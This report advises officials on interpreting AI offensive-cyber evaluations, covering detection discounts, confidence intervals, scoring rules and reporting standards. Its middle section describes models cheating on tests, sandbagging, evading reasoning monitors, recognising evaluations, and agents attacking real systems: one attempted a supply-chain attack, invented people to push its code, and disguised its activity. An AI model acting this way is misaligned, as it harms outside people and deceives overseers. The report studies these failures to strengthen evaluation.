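In the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's report, Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He wrote that it also provided no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

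Both points can be true because companies vary so much. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, especially those that fall short of official standards such as Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme of basic protections. A firm with no security staff has no defenders for a range to leave out, and Zero Energy may even underestimate the danger to such a firm.

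A firm that pays for a security team doesn't necessarily have a capable one. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published findings from red-team exercises, in which authorised testers attack an organisation as a real intruder would. One organisation's security team noticed nothing, while another caught the intrusion.

Two organisations are too few to show how often security teams miss an attack, and organisations that undergo such an exercise may not be typical. But the two cases do show that "has a security team" is too vague a description for a test or a release decision. A test on an undefended range would have been roughly accurate for the team that noticed nothing, but could have been badly wrong for the other.

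An official concerned with the overall harm from a release needs results for a range of defenders, in rough proportion to how common they are, but with extra weight on the weaker ones because criminals can choose their victims. An official worried about one power station should want a test against that station's own team, or one very like it. A test against the best team in the country would be useful to these officials only if the model won, which would give both reason to worry.

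Including human defenders is expensive. At the median time per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy add up to about 185 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven to about 470. A human team would need several shifts to watch them all, and it would learn the attackers' habits from one run to the next. Its members would also know that an attack was coming, whereas a real team spends most nights on false alarms. This would make the model look less capable than it would be against the same people on an ordinary night.

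Human red teams are a useful comparison. If skilled people and a model attack the same organisation, and its security team misses both, the model's success is weak evidence of whether it is unusually good at avoiding notice. The model may still add to the danger, because many people who could never hire a skilled team can afford an attack that costs $168.

### A rough discount for detection

Until testers have such results, an official can estimate how much a security team would reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model finishes a range of n steps with probability p when nobody is watching. If a team has the same chance d of catching and removing it at each step, then

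success with defenders = p × (1 − d)^n

The results below are for a success rate of 30% over 32 steps, as on "The Last Ones" in April. The detection rates are invented.

| Chance of removal at each step | Chance of avoiding removal for 32 steps | Success with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 29% |
| 1% | 73% | 22% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

A small chance of removal at each step has a large effect because the attack has many steps. Whether the difference between 22% and 6% matters depends on the claim. The invented example in the section on stating the claim required success in at least one attempt in ten against a network with a security team on call. A model with a 30% success rate on an undefended network would meet that standard if the chance of removal was below about 3.4% per step. The official therefore doesn't need to know the exact chance, but does need good reason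 to think it is above or below 3.4%.

The formula rests on several doubtful assumptions. The first is that every company is equally likely to notice and remove an intruder. Suppose half of them never notice one and the other half have a 5% chance of removing it at each step. The model succeeds 30% of the time against the first half and 6% against the second, an average of 18%. Using the average removal chance of 2.5% per step, the formula gives only 13%. It will underestimate the model's overall success rate whenever defenders differ this much, as CISA's findings suggest they do.

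It also assumes that defenders remove an intruder as soon as they detect it, and that the intruder has achieved nothing by then. At the technology company in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after about two hours but still lost control about ten hours later. An intruder who completes 22 of 32 steps before the defenders react may already have copied valuable files, even though the attempt would be scored as a failure on the range.

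The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. AISI's designers divided the attack into 32 stages, but a model may take hundreds of actions to complete one of them. In the defended technology company, the defender recorded 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. An attack like that is far easier to notice in some stages than in others. The formula also treats each stage as an independent chance to catch the intruder, but a team that missed the first thousand guesses would probably miss the next thousand for the same reason.

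Time may be a better measure than steps. Suppose a team takes 24 hours on average to find and remove an intruder, with a constant chance of doing so in any hour. The chance that the intruder lasts t hours is then e^(−t/24). GPT-6.2 Astra, at its median of 15.4 hours, would finish before being removed about 53% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, would finish about 17% of the time. Both models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but the faster one would be about three times as likely to succeed against this team. The times AISI published are therefore very useful to officials considering defended networks.

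The hardest assumption to check is that the model would behave the same way with defenders present. Alerts carried no penalty on AISI's April ranges, so the model had no reason to avoid triggering them. A detection rate estimated from the logs of those attempts would probably be too high for a model that was trying to avoid notice. But such a model might also work more slowly or give up some of its best options, so its success rate without defenders could be lower than 30%. These two errors would partly offset each other, and nobody can tell from the April results which is larger.

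KBY Technologies reports the NCSC's view that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable. Testers could check this without a live team by mixing the recorded activity with ordinary company traffic and asking experienced analysts when they would have raised the alarm. That would replace the invented detection rates with measured ones, but only for a model that faced no consequences for being detected. To measure what a model can do when it tries to avoid detection, testers would have to tell it that an alarm ends the attempt and then repeat the test on the range.

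## Checking whether the model recognised, cheated or left the test

The model's conduct can make the result unreliable, even though testers choose the network, the budget and the defenders. The model may behave differently because it recognises the test, reach the goal by a route the testers had ruled out, or act on real systems outside the test. The table shows how each problem affects a capability evaluation and a test of behaviour, which measures what a model tends to do.

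| Conduct | Effect on a capability result | Effect on a behaviour result | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | Too low if the model holds back | Too reassuring if it behaves well because someone is watching; too alarming if it misbehaves because nothing seems real | Written reasoning, and results under different instructions |
| Takes a forbidden shortcut | Too high if testers miss it; perhaps too low if they count it as a failure | Evidence of misbehaviour | A full log of the model's actions |
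| Acts outside the test | Too high if outside help solves the task | Evidence of misbehaviour, whatever the score | Logs of network traffic |

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions and cleaned up the exhaust only during tests. A language model can learn what tests look like from its training, without anyone programming it to detect them.

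Recognising a test spoils the result only if the model acts on that recognition. In a capability evaluation, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging threatens rule-out claims because it can make a dangerous model look harmless, but it cannot produce a false success. It could in principle explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, but not GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins there.

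*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers, two of whom work at AISI, collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

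When Claude Opus 4.6 scored a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real session, it gave the test the higher score 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 76%. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their predecessors. Small differences between models mean little, because the scores also depended on which model had produced the real sessions.

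Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. They cite Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5.

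A single rate of awareness may also fail to show what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models that believe someone is testing their capabilities are more likely to comply. This may do little harm in a capability evaluation, where testers want the model to comply, but it could make safeguards look weaker than they are. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

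Most of the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that testers told to do it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's first trends report, reports that models could sometimes underperform when instructed to, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so unprompted. That is less reassuring now that testers can't expect to catch it. According to the news site Forkast, when GPT-6 Astra was told to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor.

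If an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding something, a clean report from a monitor that catches 11% of cases should lower that estimate only to about 47%, even if the monitor never raises a false alarm. But a model that can evade a monitor when instructed to will not necessarily do so without being told to.

Realistic tasks remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. Li and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 about tests built from real software problems and from professional work. The model almost always said the motive was to get a practical task done, yet it identified the same sessions as tests about 90% of the time or more when asked where they came from.

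The computer on which a test runs can also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent (a model working through software tools) had identified the institute by name from inside an isolated environment, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Developers can reduce the problem further by testing models on real work. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks probably look less like tests, but ordinary coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack another organisation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a hacking exercise.

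### Taking a forbidden shortcut

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended route, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI tested five models on cyber tasks: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

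AISI used another language model to read the reasoning and actions in each run and flag any cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had identified. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI thinks reflects differences in how developers train them.

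A cheating rate of 14% does not mean that a model's score is 14% too high, because many attempts to cheat fail and testers catch others. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain much of Mythos Preview's success on "The Last Ones", though the reviewers could have failed to recognise a shortcut.

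The kind of shortcut also affects what a result shows about a model's hacking skill. Some models searched the internet for a published solution, which shows very little about whether they can hack. Others attacked computers that were not the target, including the one they were running on. Testers should not count a successful attack on the wrong machine as a solution to the task, but it can still be evidence of skill that a criminal could use.

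Faults in the test can encourage cheating. AISI accidentally made one task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Without a record of the model's actions, testers would have seen only a failed task.

Asking the model is a poor substitute for that record. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

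### How a scoring rule changed METR's result

Once testers find that a model has used a shortcut, they must decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026) faced this problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test contained more than 100 coding tasks, which each take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

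| How METR treats an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats in the other four attempts. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers drop those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the scoring rule alone determines whether this model's horizon is longer or shorter than 20 hours.

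Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do when no shortcut exists. Counting it as failure probably understates its ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

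If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's central estimate would have been under it by METR's standard rule and over it by either alternative. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it based this mainly on evidence from outside its own test, namely OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

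METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in observed cheating is therefore reassuring only if monitoring can still catch it.

### Acting on real systems

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Another testing organisation reported incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

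AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, asking each to solve a security challenge. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI then searched the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

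| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will use. The agent made up several people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages that later agents found and used.

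AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), which is strong evidence that a model can do this without anyone asking it to. The 21% figure is very weak evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

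AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they did not break out of their isolated environment. AISI's instructions may also have contributed to their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

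AISI could not tell how much the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. That belief affects how alarming the agent's conduct is, but not what would have happened to users if the maintainer had accepted the code. Anthropic has reported four incidents from its own evaluations that raise the same question. In those incidents, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

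### The same attack in a simulation

AISI next tested whether OpenAI's models would attempt a similar attack when they could reach only a simulated internet. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task and let it continue from there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which were published on 28 September. With its cyber filters off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

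AISI then gave clearer instructions that limited the model to a list of local targets. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so ambiguous wording cannot explain all of its behaviour. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

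OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models the other way round. After its agents broke out of a cyber evaluation in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test in which models attempted very difficult hacking tasks. They could find an extra flag in the surrounding equipment, which they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the absence of attacks in such a narrow test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

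Both results may be accurate. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled hacker. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI penalises cheating during training, and taking a planted flag may be closer to the cheating Astra learned to avoid than deceiving a software maintainer is. Astra may also have recognised one test more easily than the other.

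An official deciding whether to let Astra work unattended should give AISI's result more weight than OpenAI's zero, because AISI's test showed a failure that OpenAI's result does not disprove. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the released product would misbehave, since both tests ran without the usual safeguards.

### Realism against containment

AISI's July incident happened partly because AISI had made the test more realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, so testing a model without internet access may understate its capabilities. But a model with unrestricted access can involve people who never agreed to take part in the test.

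AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Mathur reported that AISI kept the internet off for the Zero Energy range. That protected outsiders, but the router error in that range showed that turning off the internet does not guarantee that a test is set up as intended.

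For capability evaluations, testers can recover much of the lost realism by supplying a fixed collection of tools and documents. This is harder for tests of behaviour, where the result may depend on whether the model thinks its actions are real. A simulated internet protects outsiders, but AISI named recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of its September result. A model that recognises the simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or less freely because it suspects it is being watched. The size and direction of the error are therefore unknown.

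AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attempted a similar attack on the live internet, makes this more plausible. The incident cannot be used to estimate how often Astra would attempt such an attack, because Astra is a different model from a different company.

### What to ask the testers for

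Before relying on a result, an official should ask for evidence on each of these points:

- Transcript review: How many runs did people read, how many did an automated monitor read, and what share of known cheating did the monitor catch? Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed an incident, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. Reviewers should examine actions as well as written reasoning.
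- Scoring rule: Did the testers define cheating and decide how to count it before the first run? They should also publish the result under the other reasonable rules. If the release decision changes with the rule, the test has not settled the matter.
- Isolation: Which systems could the model reach, and did someone check this from inside the test environment? A statement in the prompt that the model has no internet access is not a check. The testers should also say who was watching and how quickly they could stop a run.
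- Varied framing: Did the testers repeat the runs with different instructions, for example with and without a statement that the exercise is a test, and with an explicit list of permitted targets? A large difference shows that the result depends on how the model understands its situation. Similar results are reassuring, though less so if the model recognised every version as a test.

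## How many runs, which numbers and what to report

After testers have read the transcripts and scored any cheating, they usually have a small count, such as Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" in April. Ten more attempts by the same model could easily have produced one success, or five. An official who reads "30%" therefore needs to know which other success rates are consistent with that count.

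### Three successes in ten attempts

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of success rates consistent with the result. For three successes in ten runs, the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a range of about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the upper end would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Over many tests, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

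| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The April result doesn't quite establish even that the model beats this undefended network at least 10% of the time, because a model with a true rate of 10% would get three or more successes about 7% of the time. But exactly three successes are about 4.6 times as likely at a true rate of 30% as at 10%, so an official can reasonably think the true rate is higher than 10%.

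The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap widely. Fisher's exact test compares the checkpoints directly. If the nine successes in all twenty attempts were divided at random between the two checkpoints, the split would be at least as uneven as three to six about 37% of the time (p = 0.37), or half that if one counts only the splits that favour the newer checkpoint. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference reliable. GPT-5.5's two published results on the same range were one in ten and three in ten, and chance would produce a gap at least that large even more often (p = 0.58).

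This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good, because ten attempts each are too few to tell. Testers would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. They would need far fewer to detect a very large difference. Four successes in four attempts against none in four gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

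### What a rule-out costs

A model that breaks in one time in four will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Ten failures therefore leave room for quite a dangerous model. The usual calculation asks for the highest success rate p that would still produce n straight failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For ten failures, p is about 26%. This is a one-sided limit, because the lower end is zero.

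The next table gives the number of consecutive failures needed to support a claim that the success rate is below various levels. The price comes from AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

| Success rate to rule out | Straight failures needed | Computing cost at $85 each |
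|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $2,500 |
| 5% | 59 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $25,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $255,000 |

A single success makes the job longer. Testers who see one need 93 attempts in total to get below 5%.

A government can easily afford $5,000, so cost doesn't justify stopping at ten attempts. Staff to read the transcripts and time before the launch are probably scarcer than money. If elicitation is poor, the model may still be able to do the task no matter how many attempts fail.

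Testers can also save runs by stopping where the estimate is precise enough and continuing only where the result is still uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that does this. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports cutting 57% to 97% of the planned attempts without changing the overall conclusions, in an evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts each. That would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 attempts. The method cuts less when a model is weak and rare successes matter most, as in a rule-out. Testers must set the stopping rule before the first run, because stopping when the score looks right gives the wrong answer too often and the formulas above no longer apply.

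### More runs or more tasks

All the intervals so far describe how much the results would vary if the same test were repeated. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a technical report from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and the second is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider, and NIST notes that two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An official almost always needs generalized accuracy, because a release decision depends on how the model would perform on tasks outside the test.

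GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins were all on one network, Zero Energy, so they count as only one success in a sample of hardened networks. For the success rate across such networks, the exact method gives a range of 2.5% to 100% instead of 74% to 100%, and more runs on Zero Energy would not narrow it. An official can still argue that Zero Energy is much like other networks, but that argument has to rest on knowledge of networks, because the twelve runs don't support it.

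Whether to add runs or tasks depends on where the variation lies. With m tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(variation between tasks) / m + (variation between runs of the same task) / (m × k)

A hypothetical model solves half of all tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. With a hundred runs in total, its average score has a standard error of about 14 percentage points if it attempts ten tasks ten times each, but 5 points if it attempts a hundred tasks once each. If a model has the same chance of solving every task, the two designs give the same standard error. NIST found both patterns in real data, in two sets of questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. Repeated runs of the same question gave steadier results in the set about reading tables, while results varied less from question to question in the set about logical fallacies.

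Zero successes on many tasks are therefore more informative than zero successes on one. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 produced no full exploit on any of 41 tasks, while leading American models managed 20. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of their kind, Kimi K3 could probably solve no more than about 7% of such tasks under the same conditions. The institutes still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems, so the zero doesn't rule out other kinds of attack.

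Good elicitation also uses up tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It warns testers not to tune their prompts on the tasks whose results they report, because the score will then be too high. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. This split is hard to use with a small test suite. AISI's July comparison used 70 cyber tasks, eight of them at expert level, so the split would leave 14 to 21 tasks for the published score, including about two expert ones.

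### When the top models all pass

A test is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. AISI's six longest cyber tasks were saturated by May 2026, when Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A saturated test can still show that a weaker model lacks an ability, but not which of two strong models is more dangerous or how much harder a task either could complete.

Saturation also makes trends unreliable. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

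The revision makes a large difference to forecasts. Doubling every 8 months multiplies task length by about 2.8 a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. Starting from the 16-minute tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete reliably, task length would reach 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the estimate made three months earlier lies far outside that range, and the next two models broke the trend. Leaving models out shows whether a trend depends on one past model, but it can't show whether the next model will fit the trend.

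The error bands on AISI's chart include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. To calculate them, AISI drew 1,000 random sets of its tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result for each set. But resampling can't make up for tasks the suite lacks. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took twelve, and AISI had few timings of human experts on those six. For nearly two thirds of the suite, it relied on experts' estimates of how long a person would need.

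Other groups' estimates differ. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time for offensive cyber tasks of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also found that raising the limit on the computing budget changes how fast the frontier appears to move. In all of these sources, progress has sped up or stayed fast since 2024. An official should plan for a range of doubling times and should not expect a rule-out from last winter to hold for a model released next summer.

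### Eight months behind, or two

The choice of tests can change an evaluation's main result more than the number of runs can. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures.

| Who measured | Tests | V4 Pro's nearest match | Lag |
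|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI | 70 self-contained cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

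chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take about 28 points. Those margins are too small for luck in the runs to explain the disagreement with DeepSeek.

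The choice of tests explains much more. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but every model scored at least 90% on those, which left little room for them to differ. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, a private programming test and a partly private test of abstract reasoning. Depending on which of these two groups of tests an evaluator used, V4 Pro would have appeared either level with the best American models of that winter or well behind them.

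CAISI also had to decide how much each test should count. It weighted the five domains equally, so the single cyber benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. In a plain average of all nine benchmarks, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 percentage points. In a plain average of the five domains, it trails by 7.7. Neither choice is wrong. (V4 Pro's score on that cyber benchmark was itself an estimate from part of the test.)

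Part of the gap may come from public questions that were in V4 Pro's training data. The model did relatively badly on the two tests that CAISI considered free of this problem, which fits the idea that its public scores may overstate its ability. But it did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which came from a university's training platform, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole gap. V4 Pro may also be weaker at hacking.

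The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between the two countries, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. It added that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The White House did give CAISI a mandate to publish evaluations of Chinese models, as NIST said when it released an earlier one. CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its test suite before it saw the results. It therefore couldn't have picked the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, though a suite chosen in advance can still be a poor match for the question. In July AISI even found a narrowing gap, with leading open-weight models trailing closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

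The findings of a widening, a steady and a narrowing gap can all be true, because they are based on different measurements. An official who wants to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model with today's hacking ability should use AISI's figure, and should probably plan for the lower end of its range. The eight-month figure is relevant to a broader question about national competition.

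### What an outsider needs to see

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed checklist for such reports. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and a report gets full, half or no credit on each. The criteria assess only the report, so a developer could get top marks for fully describing a very poor test, although readers would then be able to see how poor it was.

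NIST's guidance is newer and less settled. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* came out as a first public draft in January 2026 and covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the International Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July. In a comment titled *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers argued that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should also aim to measure how consistently a model performs. The statistical companion, published in February, recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what assumptions they are making.

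The table compares the checklist and the international guidance with AISI's May post on cyber trends.

| What readers need | STREAM | International Network | AISI's May post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that would rule an ability in or out | Required, with whether testers set it beforehand | Leaves interpretation out of its scope | None |
| Model version | Required, with the likely difference from the released one | Record it | "Newer checkpoint" |
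| Runs and uncertainty | Both required | Both recommended | Ten runs per range, no interval; error bands for the trend |
| Comparison with people | Required, or a reason for its absence | Consider it | Timings for over a third of tasks |
| Disagreement over the meaning | Required | Not covered | None reported |

AISI's short post for the public is more candid about its weaknesses than many longer reports. It lists the token limit, the use of only six long tasks, the sparse data on how long humans take and the absence of defenders. Readers learn from such caveats which way the result may be wrong, but rarely by how much. AISI also didn't state in the post what score would have changed anyone's mind.

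None of the three standards has cyber ranges as its main subject. STREAM and NIST's draft are about benchmarks, and the international guidance leaves tests of agents, safeguards and human uplift out of its scope. Officials therefore have the least guidance for the tests they cite most. For a range, a report should contain at least the following:

- The counts, as in "6 of 10", with an interval and the number of different networks.
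- The plan, with a date before the first run. It should fix the number of attempts, the rule for stopping and the score that would support each conclusion.
- Every test the plan called for, including the ones that came out dull.
- The model version, the safeguards that were on, and the tools and budget.
- A comparison, such as an older model or a human expert on the same network.
- The time between the results and the release. STREAM asks for this too, because a test that ends the night before a launch can't have had much influence on it.

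An entry that met these requirements could be quite short. Here is an invented one:

> We tested the 3 March checkpoint of Model X with refusals reduced. It succeeded in 0 of 59 attempts, at up to 100 million tokens each. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is 5%. We fixed the number of attempts and the 5% threshold on 20 February. The test used one network with no defenders. An older model succeeded in 4 of 59 attempts. The results were complete 12 days before release. Two of nine reviewers thought our tools were too weak to support a rule-out.

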